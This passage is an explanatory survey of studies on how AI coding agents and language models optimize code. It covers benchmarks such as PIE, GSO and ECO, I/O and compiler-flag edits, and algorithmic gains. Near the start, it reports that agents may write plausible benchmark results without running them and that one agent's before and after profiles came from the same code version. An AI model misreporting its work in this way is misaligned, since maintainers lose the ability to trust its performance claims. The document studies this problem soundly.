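Among agent pull requests with evidence, the share that relied mainly on benchmarks rose from 31.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later, when the human share was 58.7%. This trend makes an earlier pilot study out of date, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which found that 45.7% of 324 agent pull requests reported any validation, compared with 63.6% of 83 human ones.

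Peng and colleagues didn't rerun any of the code, and they warn that agents may have learned to write plausible benchmark results without running the benchmarks.

Qi and colleagues did rerun some. In their sample, 15% of merged fixes and 20% of rejected ones came with a measurement, and 11% of all fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Such a test can be too loose to be useful. One allowed 100 ms for a call that took about 0.04 ms before the fix. Maintainers asked for a measurement in only 3% of rejections.

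The researchers tried to rerun 30 rejected fixes that came with a measurement, and 23 of them ran. They counted a claimed improvement as reproduced if the new measurement showed at least half of it.

- Six claims were reproduced, four were partly reproduced and 13 were not. The median speedup was 1.02×.
- A fix to Rsbuild, a tool for building websites, promised 2× to 7× but was slower than the original at every input size.
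- A fix to an add-on for the 3D program Blender made one benchmark 57 times slower. The agent's "before" and "after" profiles had both come from the same version of the code.

Each version ran only three times, and an AI agent had to write the workload for 16 of the fixes, so some of these claims might hold in ordinary use.

Qi and colleagues tested 30 merged fixes more thoroughly, running each version 12 times on each of three input sizes. To pass, a fix had to make the code at least 5% faster on the largest input and achieve any speedup claimed for it. Eighteen passed, three made the code faster but fell short of the claimed speedup, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. The researchers had picked fixes that were practical to rebuild and that changed a test, so these proportions may not hold for merged fixes in general.

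They also generated new tests for the lines each fix changed. In 14 of the 30 merged fixes, the new code behaved differently from the old on inputs the original tests hadn't covered.

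## Faster input and output

Most of the I/O edits in PIE's rewrites replaced C++'s cin and cout with C's scanf and printf. Both versions read the same numbers, but their speeds differ because of how often the program calls the operating system and how much work it does for each number.

### System calls and buffers

To read a file or print to the screen, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system. *FASE* (2025), a paper on testing processor designs, describes a program that multiplies two matrices. The multiplication runs entirely in user mode, where the processor limits what a program may do. Printing the result with printf eventually triggers the system call "write". The processor then switches to the operating system, which checks the request, deals with the device and returns control to the program.

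This switch takes much longer than adding two numbers, so programs use a buffer to avoid switching for every number they read or print. A buffer is a block of memory that holds text on its way in or out. When reading, the program fetches several thousand characters with one system call, then takes them from the buffer as needed. When printing, it collects text in the buffer and sends it all at once when the buffer is full. Sending the text before the buffer is full is called flushing.

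Suppose a program prints 100,000 lines of 10 characters each, and a system call takes half a microsecond (an invented but plausible figure). If the program flushes after every line, the system calls take 50 ms. If it instead flushes an 8,192-character buffer only when full, it makes about 120 calls, which take 0.06 ms.

### Slow defaults in C++

The following program reads n numbers and prints the running total after each one:

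```cpp
#include <iostream>
using namespace std;

int main() {
    long long n, x, total = 0;
    cin >> n;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        cin >> x;
        total += x;
        cout << total << endl;
    }
}
```

It is slow for three reasons.

- C++ keeps cin and cout in step with C's input and output functions, so that a program can use both. In the library that comes with GCC, a widely used compiler, this means that cin has no buffer of its own. It takes characters one at a time from C's buffer, with a function call for each.
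- C++ also ties cin to cout, so every read from cin first flushes cout. This makes sure that a question appears on the screen before the program waits for the answer.
- The word endl ends the line and flushes cout as well.

The faster version has two new lines and replaces endl with a plain newline character:

```cpp
#include <iostream>
using namespace std;

int main() {
    ios::sync_with_stdio(false);
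    cin.tie(nullptr);
    long long n, x, total = 0;
    cin >> n;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        cin >> x;
        total += x;
        cout << total << '\n';
    }
}
```

Replacing endl or untying cin alone would hardly reduce the number of system calls, because endl flushes each line as it is written and a tied cin flushes any pending output before the next read. A researcher who tested the two edits separately could wrongly conclude that flushing doesn't slow the program.

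### Turning text into numbers

Once the text is in the buffer, the program still has to convert it into numbers. To read "4096", it starts with 4, then repeatedly multiplies by ten and adds the next digit. For each number, cin also checks for earlier errors and looks up regional settings, such as whether commas separate thousands. C's scanf does less checking but interprets a format code such as "%d" on every call.

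A programmer can avoid most of this with a hand-written reader, which skips spaces, notes any minus sign and converts the digits. Some of these readers fetch one character at a time with C's getchar function. The fastest usually load the whole input into memory at once and step through it. All of these methods read every character, so switching between them gives a constant-factor gain.

*ECO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes optimization hints for language models. One of its rules finds each use of cin and cout and adds a hint to replace them with scanf and printf. The paper's example program reads only two numbers and prints their greatest common divisor, so there is almost no reading time to save.

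Extra printing can also slow a program down. When Kim and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to explain its reasoning before optimizing, it sped programs up by an average of 1.39× with five attempts, compared with 1.44× without the explanation. They blame the difference mainly on debugging messages that the model added to the programs.

### The Python version

Python's input() function returns one line of text. Each call also flushes the program's output and checks whether the text is coming from a keyboard. A program that reads one number per line might use it like this:

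```python
n = int(input())
numbers = [int(input()) for _ in range(n)]
```

The faster version reads the whole file through sys.stdin, Python's standard input, and then splits it into numbers:

```python
import sys
n, *numbers = map(int, sys.stdin.buffer.read().split())
```

Reading all the input at once replaces the separate input() calls with a single read, but holds the whole file in memory. A smaller change is to use sys.stdin.readline(), which still reads line by line but skips input()'s extra work. It keeps the newline at the end of each line, so a program that compares the line with "yes" will fail unless it removes the newline first.

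How a program reads input and prints output can affect benchmark scores. *ECCO* (Waghjale, Veerendranath and Wang, 2024) tests models on Python contest programs from the same collection that PIE uses. It runs each program from start to finish on a cloud machine, so the measured time includes reading and printing.

### How much faster reading can help

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole program when only one part of it gets faster. If that part takes a fraction p of the original running time and becomes s times faster, then:

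speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If reading takes 60% of a program's running time and becomes four times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.4 + 0.15), or 1.82×. Even if reading took no time, the other 40% would remain, so the speedup could not exceed 2.5×.

| Share of time spent reading | Reading 4× faster | Reading takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08× | 1.11× |
| 60% | 1.82× | 2.50× |
| 90% | 3.08× | 10.00× |

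If an I/O edit alone gives a speedup of S, then input and output must have taken at least 1 − 1/S of the original time. For such an edit to reach 6.86×, the average for PIE's best model, a program would have to spend at least 85% of its time on I/O. Smaller speedups are easier to explain this way. In *ECCO*, the best average from prompting alone was 2.26×, which would require at least 56%.

To find p for a program, a researcher can time a version that reads the input and prints output of the same length but skips the computation. The value of p depends on the compiler, the machine and the input, so a value measured on one set-up may not apply to another.

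Running times recorded by contest sites are a poor measure of how much a faster input reader helps. Shypula and colleagues found two identical submissions to the same problem whose recorded times differed by a factor of 2.44. If the two had used different readers, someone could easily have credited the reader with the whole difference.

### Why contest programs gain so much

A contest site runs the whole program on a text file, so the program has to convert every number from text. Many solutions then do little with each number. The duplicated program, for example, reads a list of numbers and finds a route along it, in steps of one or two places, that minimizes the sum of the differences between consecutive numbers on the route. This takes only a few arithmetic operations per number. Converting a five-digit number from text takes about as many, even without cin's extra checks.

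The same program also contains a hand-written input reader called getInt, built on getchar, but never uses it and reads with cin instead. Shypula and colleagues explain that the file is template code, which they found in several submissions, so at least some competitors keep a fast reader ready for when they need it.

They have good reason to, because the time limit covers the whole run and slow input code can make a program with a good algorithm fail. Running faster than the limit brings no benefit in a contest that only checks whether a program meets it, but PIE's average speedup rises with every further reduction in running time.

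A few problems also strongly influence that average. Kim and colleagues report that more than 600 of the 978 pairs in PIE's test set come from three problems, including 481 from one problem. If those problems involve a lot of reading input and little computing, I/O edits will seem more valuable than they are across contest problems in general. Kim and colleagues used at most 10 programs per problem in their own tests.

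Faster input and output matters much less in tests that call a function directly. If the test passes the function a list already in memory and gets the result back as a value, the function doesn't have to read or print any text, so a faster reader makes no difference to the score.

Benchmarks built from larger codebases also tend to focus on other bottlenecks. None of the four kinds that Cui and colleagues built into PERFOPT-Bench involves reading input or printing output. Maintained software can still have slow I/O, but the delay often comes from a disk, database or network, and switching from cin to scanf doesn't speed those up.

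### How PIE's simulator counts I/O

PIE times programs in the gem5 simulator, which can handle system calls in two ways. In full-system mode, gem5 boots an operating system such as Linux inside the simulation. In system call emulation (SE) mode, gem5 handles the calls itself, as *The gem5 Simulator* (2020) explains.

SE mode makes system calls almost free. According to Babaie, in *Running Things on gem5*, a set of training slides, it treats each system call as a single instruction and doesn't simulate I/O devices. But it does simulate the code that runs in user mode, including the work of taking characters from a buffer and turning them into numbers. The two modes therefore give different credit to different I/O edits:

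| Edit | Time saved in SE mode | Time saved in full-system mode |
|---|---|---|
| Faster conversion of text into numbers | Counted | Counted |
| Fewer function calls per character | Counted | Counted |
| Fewer flushes | Only the part in user mode | Also the operating system's part |

gem5art, a project with tutorials for the simulator, recommends full-system mode as more realistic when a program interacts heavily with the operating system. *Anatomy of the gem5 Simulator* (2025) uses only that mode because it is closer to real hardware.

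Shypula and colleagues don't say which mode they used. They call gem5 a "full system simulator", but that may just describe what gem5 can do. The processor settings they cite, darchr's *gem5 skylake config*, include scripts for both modes. SE mode seems more likely, because they ran over 42.8 million simulations and Babaie recommends it for speed when the operating system doesn't matter. If so, PIE underestimates how much a program would gain on a real computer from removing endl or untying cin. It would still count all the user-mode time a program saves by switching to scanf.

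Start-up time also matters on small inputs. Many programs are dynamically linked, meaning they load shared libraries when they start. *gem5 dynamic linked executables in syscall emulation*, a page of technical notes, reports that a dynamically linked program ran about 200 times as many instructions as the same program with its libraries built in. This could affect small simulations, according to the notes.

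A rewrite that removes cin and cout may no longer need to load or set up the C++ stream library. For the program that reads two numbers and prints their greatest common divisor, this could save more time than reading the input faster. The time saved would come from the program's fixed overhead, but a researcher would probably label the change as an I/O edit.

A researcher can exclude start-up from the measurement by resetting gem5's statistics once the program is running. Babaie advises adding the reset command to the program's source code, which would be an extra step for every contest program in a dataset like PIE.

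### Where the edits break

Turning off synchronization is safe only if the program doesn't mix C++ and C functions on the same input or output. Otherwise, cin may load several thousand characters into its own buffer, so scanf starts reading from a later point or finds nothing left. Text from cout and printf can also come out in the wrong order. A model that replaces only some of the calls can easily introduce these bugs.

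Switching from cout to printf can change the output even when the calculation is correct. By default, cout prints 2.5 as "2.5", but printf with the usual "%f" format prints "2.500000". Some contest checkers accept both, but an exact text comparison against "2.5" will reject the second.

Reading strings into fixed-size arrays is riskier. In one example pair from *ECO*, the faster program replaces a C++ string, which grows as needed, with an array of 100,005 characters. It fills the array with getchar until it reaches a newline. If the line is too long, or the file ends without a newline, the program writes past the end of the array and may crash or corrupt other data.

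In another pair, which Shypula and colleagues use as an example in a prompt, the faster program works only if each line ends with a single character. It reads a number and then calls getchar once to skip the newline. Files made on Windows often end each line with two characters, so the program would treat the second as the first letter of the text. The slower program uses cin, which skips both.

Some hand-written input readers use getchar_unlocked, a version of getchar that doesn't lock the input buffer. Locking prevents two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, from changing the buffer at once. Without the lock, they may read the same character twice or skip one. Omitting it is safe in a single-threaded contest program, but not in a server where several threads share the same input.

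Interactive programs need to flush their output. In some contest problems, the program prints a query and the contest site replies. If the query stays in the buffer, the program and the site wait for each other until time runs out. Reading the whole input first causes the same problem, because the later replies don't exist yet. Tests that supply all the input in advance won't reveal either bug.

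## Compiler flags, loop unrolling and other small edits

Faster reading and printing shortens only a program's I/O time. To speed up the computation, programmers make small edits such as unrolling a loop or replacing a vector with an array. The compiler makes many of these changes itself, so whether a manual edit helps depends heavily on the baseline's compiler settings.

### What the flags change

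A compiler flag is a setting in the command that compiles a program. Four of them matter most for C and C++ programs compiled with GCC or Clang:

| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| -O2 | Turns on most standard optimizations, such as removing repeated calculations and copying small functions into the code that calls them |
| -O3 | Adds more aggressive ones, especially for loops, often at the cost of a larger program |
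| -march=native | Lets the compiler use every instruction that the compiling machine's processor supports |
| -ffast-math | Lets the compiler rearrange decimal arithmetic as if computers did it exactly |

GCC does little optimization by default, so adding the -O3 flag can make a program much faster with no change to its code. PIE rules out this source of speedup by compiling every program with -O3.

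The step from -O2 to -O3 is usually smaller, and its size depends on the compiler version. PIE uses GCC 9.3, which vectorizes loops (uses single instructions that each handle several numbers) at -O3 but not at -O2. Since version 12, GCC has also done some vectorization at -O2.

With -march=native, the compiler can use wider versions of these instructions. Any 64-bit Intel or AMD processor can add four ordinary integers at once, and one with the AVX2 instructions can add eight. But a program compiled this way may crash on an older processor.

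### Why -ffast-math can change the answer

Computers store most decimal numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. Take the sum of these four numbers, stored in C++'s usual double format:

10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶, 1

Near 10¹⁶, a double can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again. From left to right, the running total is 10¹⁶, 10¹⁶, 0 and 1.

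A vectorized loop might keep two totals, one for the first and third numbers and one for the second and fourth. These totals are 0 and 2, so the answer is 2. That happens to be the exact sum, but the original program printed 1, so an equivalence check that compares outputs exactly would reject the new version.

Without -ffast-math, the compiler must add the numbers in their original order, which normally prevents it from vectorizing a sum of doubles, so the flag can speed up numerical programs a great deal. In most sums, the results with and without the flag differ only in the last few digits, and many tests allow for that.

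The flag also lets the compiler assume that no calculation produces "not a number" (NaN), the special value for results such as 0/0. Many programs use NaN to mark missing data, so the compiler may delete their checks for missing values, which can change the output far more than rounding does.

### Settings inside the source file

A benchmark can fix the compile command, but a C++ file can contain instructions to the compiler, known as pragmas. These two lines work in GCC:

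```cpp
#pragma GCC optimize("O3,fast-math")
#pragma GCC target("avx2")
```

The lines `#pragma GCC optimize("Ofast")` and `#pragma GCC target("avx2")` apply to the functions that come after them. The first turns on `-O3` and `-ffast-math`, and the second allows AVX2 instructions. Contest programmers often use such lines because the contest site sets the compile command and they control only the source file. A model trained on contest programs can learn to add them too.

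If the benchmark compiles with -O2, a rewrite with these lines runs under different settings from the original. PIE already compiles with -O3, so requesting it again would do nothing, but the other two settings could still make a difference.

A researcher can measure the effect of a rewrite's pragmas by adding them to the original program. Suppose the original takes 100 ms, the rewrite takes 50 ms, and the original with the pragmas takes 55 ms. The pragmas then account for a 1.82× speedup, and the rest of the rewrite for only a further 1.10×.

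### Flags in maintained software

An agent working on a whole codebase can often edit the build files directly, but mature projects tend to have sensible settings already. In one GSO task, the agent had to speed up the blending of semi-transparent images in a version of the Pillow library. It added -mavx2 and -O3 to the build file. Shetty and colleagues say this was ineffective because the project already uses optimized builds by default. (Their paper attributes the attempt to Claude 3.5 in one place and to o4-mini in another.)

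The human expert instead wrote the vector instructions by hand. That version processes eight pixels at a time with AVX2, or four with an older instruction set, and handles any remaining pixels one by one. A flag only allows the compiler to use such instructions, and the compiler still has to work out how to vectorize the loop.

The same researchers found that o4-mini avoided substantial changes in nearly 30% of its attempts. In over 60% of the failed attempts they examined, the agent's patch was at most 15% as large as the expert's. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and GSO scores have since risen a lot.

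In the PERFOPT-Bench task T1_build_perf, the agent may change build settings to speed up the database SQLite, which has about 300,000 lines of code. The problem summary reads "Query performance below expected", so the agent has to work out for itself that the build may be at fault. Cui and colleagues list compiler flags, feature switches and processor-specific options among the weaknesses they planted across the benchmark.

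On T1, six of the seven combinations of model and framework have a valid result, with speedups from 1.09× to 1.28×. No other task of the 12 has a best score as low as 1.28×, and on ten of them at least one combination exceeded 10×. Each combination was run only once, so the differences between them on T1 may be mostly noise.

### Rewrites the compiler already makes

Compilers also replace short sequences of instructions with faster ones, a technique called peephole optimization. For example, a program might shift the number 4 to the right by x binary places and keep only the last binary digit. Since 4 is 100 in binary, the result is 1 only when x is 2. The compiler can replace both operations with the comparison x == 2.

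LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, lacked this rule until a contributor added it. But making such a change by hand, like replacing a multiplication by 8 with a shift, usually saves nothing because the compiler would have done the same.

Adding a missing rule to the compiler is more useful, because it can speed up every program that contains the pattern. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, gave agents 19 such tasks. No agent matched the human developers on both correctness and benefit. For the shift example, OpenAI's Codex wrote a rule that was too narrow. The human rule also covers the related case where the program shifts 15 instead of 4 and the compiler can test whether x is less than 4.

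### Unrolling a loop

This loop adds up n whole numbers:

```cpp
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total += a[i];
```

For each number, the program also increases i and checks whether it has reached the end. Unrolling the loop by four spreads that work over four numbers:

```cpp
int i = 0;
for (; i + 3 < n; i += 4) {
    total += a[i];
    total += a[i + 1];
    total += a[i + 2];
    total += a[i + 3];
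}
for (; i < n; i++)
    total += a[i];
```

The second loop handles up to three leftover numbers. With a million numbers, the program now makes about 250,000 checks instead of a million, but it still does a million additions, so the gain is only a constant factor.

At -O3, the edit is unlikely to help. The compiler can vectorize the short version, adding four or eight numbers per instruction, and it often also unrolls the result. The longer version may be slower if the compiler fails to recognize the pattern.

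If the numbers are doubles, unrolling can help, provided each position gets its own total:

```cpp
double t0 = 0, t1 = 0, t2 = 0, t3 = 0;
int i = 0;
for (; i + 3 < n; i += 4) {
    t0 += a[i];
    t1 += a[i + 1];
    t2 += a[i + 2];
    t3 += a[i + 3];
}
double total = t0 + t1 + t2 + t3;
for (; i < n; i++)
    total += a[i];
```

When a loop adds floating-point numbers into one total, each addition has to wait for the one before it, which takes about four processor cycles on many machines. Splitting the sum across four totals lets the processor overlap the additions and finish in roughly a quarter of the time, if memory can supply the numbers quickly enough. The compiler can't make this change without -ffast-math because it reorders the additions, and the last digits of the result may differ. The same is true when a programmer makes the change by hand.

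Unrolling can also slow a program down. If a loop unrolled by four usually handles only two or three numbers, the program makes an extra check and then processes them all in the second loop, which handles leftovers. Longer code also takes up more of the processor's instruction cache, which can slow the rest of the program. It is also easy to forget the second loop, and tests won't reveal the mistake if all their lists have lengths divisible by four.

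### Arrays, preallocation and memory layout

Replacing a C++ vector with a plain array is a common small edit in PIE. A vector is a list that can grow while the program runs, and an array has a fixed size. With -O3, reading an element usually takes the same instructions in both, so the edit does little to speed up a program that creates one large vector and then mostly reads from it. Without optimization, each read from a vector involves a function call, so the array is much faster.

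The swap helps more when a program creates many small vectors, because each one needs its own memory allocation. It also helps with a grid stored as a vector of vectors, where each row is a separate block of memory. A single array keeps the rows together and saves a step in finding each element. But a fixed array can overflow, and a very large one declared inside a function can crash the program.

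Often most of the benefit is available without giving up the vector. When a vector runs out of space, it requests a larger block and moves its contents there. Preallocation avoids this by reserving enough space in advance:

```cpp
vector<int> v;
v.reserve(n);
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    v.push_back(i * i);
```

GCC's vector doubles its capacity each time it fills up, so it copies each item only once or twice on average. Some programs instead grow a list by a fixed amount, which is far more expensive for long lists:

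| Growth method | Items copied for a list of 1 million | Items copied for a list of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 more places each time | 49.5 million | 4,995 million |
| Doubling | 1.0 million | 16.8 million |
| Space reserved in advance | 0 | 0 |

Preallocating a list is only a constant-factor gain over doubling its capacity each time it fills. If the list would otherwise grow by a fixed number of slots each time, preallocation is an algorithmic gain, because it avoids copying that grows with the square of the list's length.

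One of GSO's successful patches made the second kind of change. In pandas, a data analysis library, a lookup function extended its result by 10,000 places whenever it ran out of room. Claude 3.5 made the function count the matches first and then reserve exactly enough space. The human expert had kept the repeated resizing but improved how the result grew.

Gains over doubling are usually modest. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *ECO: An AI-Driven Code Efficiency Optimizer for Warehouse Scale Computers*, timed six ways of adding a reservation to C++ code, on lists of 8 to 4,096 items. The edits cut processor time by between 0.4% and 13.8%. (This ECO is a Google system, unrelated to the one by Kim, Hahn and colleagues that writes hints for models.)

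A misplaced reservation can slow a program down. If the program adds items in small batches and reserves just enough space for each one, GCC's vector no longer doubles its capacity, and the program copies the whole list with each batch.

Memory layout affects speed because a processor fetches data in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. Suppose a program stores a million particles, each with eight 8-byte values, and adds up only their x positions. If each particle's values are stored together, the processor fetches 64 bytes for every 8 it needs. If each of the eight values has its own array, the program uses every byte it fetches and moves an eighth as much data. But if the program often needs all eight values of a random particle, this layout makes it fetch eight blocks instead of one.

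Compilers can sometimes reorder simple loops to suit the data's layout in memory, but they rarely change the layout itself because other parts of the program may depend on it. A programmer or model that takes the whole program into account can therefore still gain some speed by changing the layout.

### Timing small gains

Small edits often save only a few percent, which is easy to confuse with noise. Shypula and colleagues timed programs against identical copies and measured a mean "speedup" of 1.12×, with a standard deviation of 0.36. A real gain of 5% would be hard to detect amid that much variation.

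The mean was above 1× partly because averaging speedup ratios gives an inflated result when run times vary. Suppose a program takes one second in half of its runs and two seconds in the other half. Timing it against an identical copy gives four equally likely speedups: 1×, 2×, 0.5× and 1×. Their average is 1.125×, even though neither copy is faster.

Some scoring rules make this worse. Counting a slowdown as 1× raises the average to 1.25×, and keeping the fastest of eight identical copies raises it to about 1.5×. PIE uses both rules, which is one reason it needed a simulator.

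On a real machine, the usual remedy is to repeat the measurement. If single runs vary by a standard deviation s and the true gain is d, both as a share of the running time, a rough minimum for the number of runs of each version is:

runs = 8 × (s/d)²

With 10% variation between runs, confirming a 5% gain takes at least 32 runs of each version, and confirming a 1% gain takes at least 800. These counts are valid only if the runs are independent. Alternating the two versions helps, since otherwise a busy period on the machine may affect only one of them.

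Another option is to predict the gain, as Xu and colleagues do with a tool that estimates how many processor cycles a short piece of machine code needs. The estimate has no timing noise, but it doesn't show how much faster the whole program runs.

### Model patches for 65 Java tasks

Many model-written optimizations of maintained software have no noticeable effect when timed carefully. Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025), in *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, collected 65 past changes with which developers had made code measurably faster, so the researchers knew that an improvement was possible in each case. The changes came from four Java projects, including the messaging system Kafka and the database engine Presto.

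Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, received the original code. Some prompts also contained a description of the problem, the developers' benchmark, or both. The models could repair patches that failed to compile or pass the tests, but they couldn't profile or time the code.

Java translates a program into machine code while it runs, so the first runs are often slow. Yi and colleagues discarded ten warm-up rounds, then took 50 one-second measurements for each benchmark. They accepted a task only if the developer's improvement was statistically significant and at least medium in size.

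The published results allow a count of patches with little or no effect. For each task and prompt, the researchers report one representative patch from three attempts. These are the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Prompt | Tasks with a working patch | Speed within 5% of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 40 | 21 |
| Code, problem description and benchmark | 41 | 8 |

When the models were given only the code, about half of their working patches barely changed the program's speed. Across all four models, 59% of the patches from code-only prompts missed the part of the program the developer had targeted, compared with 5% when the prompt described the problem. Patches that missed the target had a median speedup of 1.01×, while those that used the developer's approach had a median of 2.27×.

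In one Presto task, the developer found a bottleneck and achieved a 38.5× speedup. The models' patches produced almost no speedup (about 1×), and Yi and colleagues describe these edits as unrelated and ineffective micro-optimizations.

Some patches slowed the code down. The networking library Netty keeps used objects in a queue for reuse. The developer made it take the most recently returned object instead of the oldest, because the newer one is more likely to still be in the processor's cache. This made the code 1.21 times as fast. DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed a different problem and rewrote a frequently used function, and the code ran at as little as 0.34 times its original speed. The researchers suspect that the function had become too long for Java to copy into the code that calls it.

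In a Kafka task, however, a small edit outperformed the developer's complex, platform-specific change, which gave a 1.05× speedup. Several model patches reached speedups between 2.3× and 2.6× by handling the data in chunks, which reduced the number of function calls.

### Thirty-four edits to openTSNE

An agent that can time the code it edits can discard the edits that don't help. In *Is Manual Software Optimization a Thing of the Past?*, Poličar, Špendl and Hočevar (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 openTSNE, a mature program that human developers had already optimized heavily. The program draws maps of large datasets in which similar items appear close together. Poličar is one of its original developers.

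The agent worked overnight on the stage that places the points, which normally takes 80–90% of the running time. It ran the project's 174 tests after every change and kept only changes that made the program faster. It tried about 60 ideas and kept 34. For 500,000 points, this stage became 4.4 to 7.7 times faster, depending on the method and the number of processor threads:

| Method | Threads | Before | After |
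|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes–Hut | 1 | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Barnes–Hut | 8 | 12 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| FIt-SNE | 1 | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| FIt-SNE | 8 | 140 seconds | 28 seconds |

The growth rate stayed at O(N log N) for Barnes–Hut and O(N) for FIt-SNE. Most of the edits that Poličar and colleagues describe are familiar, such as a better memory layout, code for special cases and more parallel work. The agent also simplified the mathematics of one step in FIt-SNE, which cut that step's time by about a quarter. The agent lowered the growth rate in two other projects, one on gene sets and one on counting small patterns in networks.

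If all 34 edits had contributed equally, each would have made the stage only about 4% to 6% faster. Some probably did much more and others almost nothing. An agent that stopped after one or two typical edits would have made the stage only slightly faster.

By Amdahl's law, the whole program speeds up less than the stage the agent worked on. If that stage took 80–90% of the original time, these speedups would make a complete run about 2.6 to 4.6 times faster.

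Constant-factor gains can be far larger when the starting point is slow. In a 2020 article in *Science*, Leiserson and colleagues started with a simple Python program that multiplied two large matrices and improved it in steps. They moved to faster languages, used all the machine's processor cores, arranged the work to suit the cache and added vector instructions. The final version was more than 60,000 times faster, although the number of multiplications still grew with the cube of the matrix size. openTSNE was already efficient, so it had much less room for such gains.

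### Small savings across Google's data centers

A small gain can also save a lot of computing if the code runs on enough machines. A 1% saving in a program that keeps 100,000 processor cores busy frees 1,000 of them. Google built ECO to find such savings in code too minor to justify an engineer's time.

ECO starts from past changes by Google's engineers that made code faster. It looks for similar code elsewhere in the company, but only in functions whose measured processor use is high enough to matter. A language model writes the edit, and the system runs the affected tests and has the model review the edit. A human responsible for the code then decides whether to accept the change. Afterwards, ECO tracks the change's effect on processor use.

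Many of the edits are tiny. In one of the paper's examples, a function looks up a record and copies it:

```cpp
Loc value = map.at(key);
```

The faster version refers to the record where it is:

```cpp
const Loc& value = map.at(key);
```

This is safe only if the original record stays in place and unchanged while the function uses it. A compiler must prove that an optimization is correct before applying it, and often it can't. A model can use the surrounding code and comments to judge whether the change is safe. Its judgment may be wrong, so ECO still needs tests and human review.

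Lin and colleagues report that ECO has made over 6,400 changes to Google's code, affecting more than 25,000 lines, or about four lines per change. The changes save the equivalent of several hundred thousand standard processor cores. Google had to undo fewer than 0.5% of them.

These figures cover only the changes that passed review. Without asking for anything further, reviewers accepted about 40% of the edits that removed copies or reserved space for vectors, but only 5% of those that removed repeated lookups in a map (a structure that stores values by key). The lookup edits often changed the program's behaviour in cases the model had overlooked.

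Human reviewers also misjudge small edits. In one case, ECO proposed a correct change to a map lookup, and the reviewer suggested a different function instead. After the team used the reviewer's version, processor use rose sharply and Google had to reverse the change.

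## Better algorithms

Small edits like the ones at Google usually save a similar share of the running time at every input size, while the gain from a better algorithm grows with the input. On small inputs, a better algorithm can make a program slower, because an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly often does more work at each step.

### Break-even points

Suppose a program compares every item in a list with every other item, which takes 2n² nanoseconds for n items. A new version sorts the list first and takes 400·n·log₂(n) nanoseconds. Both costs are invented. Dividing the first by the second gives the speedup:

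speedup = 2n² / (400·n·log₂ n) = n / (200·log₂ n)

| n | Old version | New version | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 ms | 0.27 ms | 0.08× |
| 1,000 | 2 ms | 4 ms | 0.50× |
| 2,200 | 9.7 ms | 9.8 ms | 0.99× |
| 10,000 | 200 ms | 53 ms | 3.8× |
| 100,000 | 20 s | 0.66 s | 30× |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 8 s | 251× |

The new version is about 13 times slower than the old one at n = 100, about as fast near n = 2,200 and about 250 times faster at n = 1,000,000. A benchmark that tests only lists of up to 1,000 items would show a slowdown.

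Constant factors determine where the break-even point falls. If a programmer tunes the new version so that each step takes half as long, it breaks even at about 1,000 items instead of 2,200. An agent may therefore discard a better algorithm because it timed only a rough version on a small input.

Programmers often keep both methods and choose between them by input size. For example, GCC's sorting function uses a simple O(n²) method on short stretches of a list because that method has little overhead.

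Some changes help inputs of one size at the expense of another. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Python libraries. One change to NumPy made operations on small arrays faster but added overhead for large ones. A change to pandas slowed down operations on short tables to fix a problem with long ones. The maintainers accepted both because they cared more about the inputs that benefited.

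### Growth rates in PIE's examples

It isn't always obvious whether an edit counts as an algorithmic gain. Shypula and colleagues show five rewrites by models, and only the one that replaces sorting with a single pass clearly lowers the rate at which running time grows with input size.

| Task | Work in the slow program | Work in the fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Count the numbers that lie in all of n ranges | O(n log n) | O(n) |
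| Print the 2k−1 numbers centred on x | 2 million steps, then O(k) | O(k) |
| Print a similar list, with fewer checks | O(k) | O(k) |
| Compute the factorial of n | About 100,000 multiplications | About n multiplications |
| Find a multiple of A that leaves remainder C when divided by B | 1 million steps | B steps |

In the second row, the slow program searches from −1,000,000 to 1,000,000 for x, while the fast program calculates the first number to print as x−k+1. This better method is an algorithmic gain only in the broad sense, because the search it removes is a fixed amount of work. Big-O notation ignores fixed work, so both programs are O(k).

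If the limit were a variable R instead of one million, the slow program would take O(R + k) time and the fast one would still take O(k), so the same edit would lower the growth rate.

The edit saves a fixed amount of time, however it is labeled. If each step of the search takes one nanosecond, the search takes 2 ms. Removing the search gives a speedup of about 3× in a program that needs 1 ms to start and has little to print, but only about 1.2× if printing takes another 10 ms.

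The factorial program helps only when n is small. Suppose each multiplication takes 5 nanoseconds and the program again needs 1 ms to start. The slow version always takes 1.5 ms. For n = 10, the fast version makes about 10,000 times fewer multiplications, but the whole program is only 1.5 times as fast. For n = 50,000, it is 1.2 times as fast.

The slow version would be better for a program that had to answer many requests, because it stores every factorial it computes and could look up the result for any further request. If the average n were 50,000, the stored table would save time from the third request on.

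In the last row, the slow program tries 1,000 values for each of two unknowns. The fast one tries B values for one unknown and replaces the second loop with a remainder operation. It also gives correct answers for a wider range of inputs. With A = 5,000, B = 3 and C = 2, the correct answer is yes, because 5,000 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 2. The slow program would have to subtract 3 from 5,000 1,666 times to reach 2, but it stops at 999 and outputs no. A test that used these inputs and treated the slow program's output as correct would wrongly reject the fast program.

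### GSO: five successes

Benchmarks built from software libraries give some idea of how often agents find better methods. When GSO came out in May 2025, Shetty and colleagues described five tasks on which a model had matched the human expert's speedup. In three of them, the human had made the deeper change:

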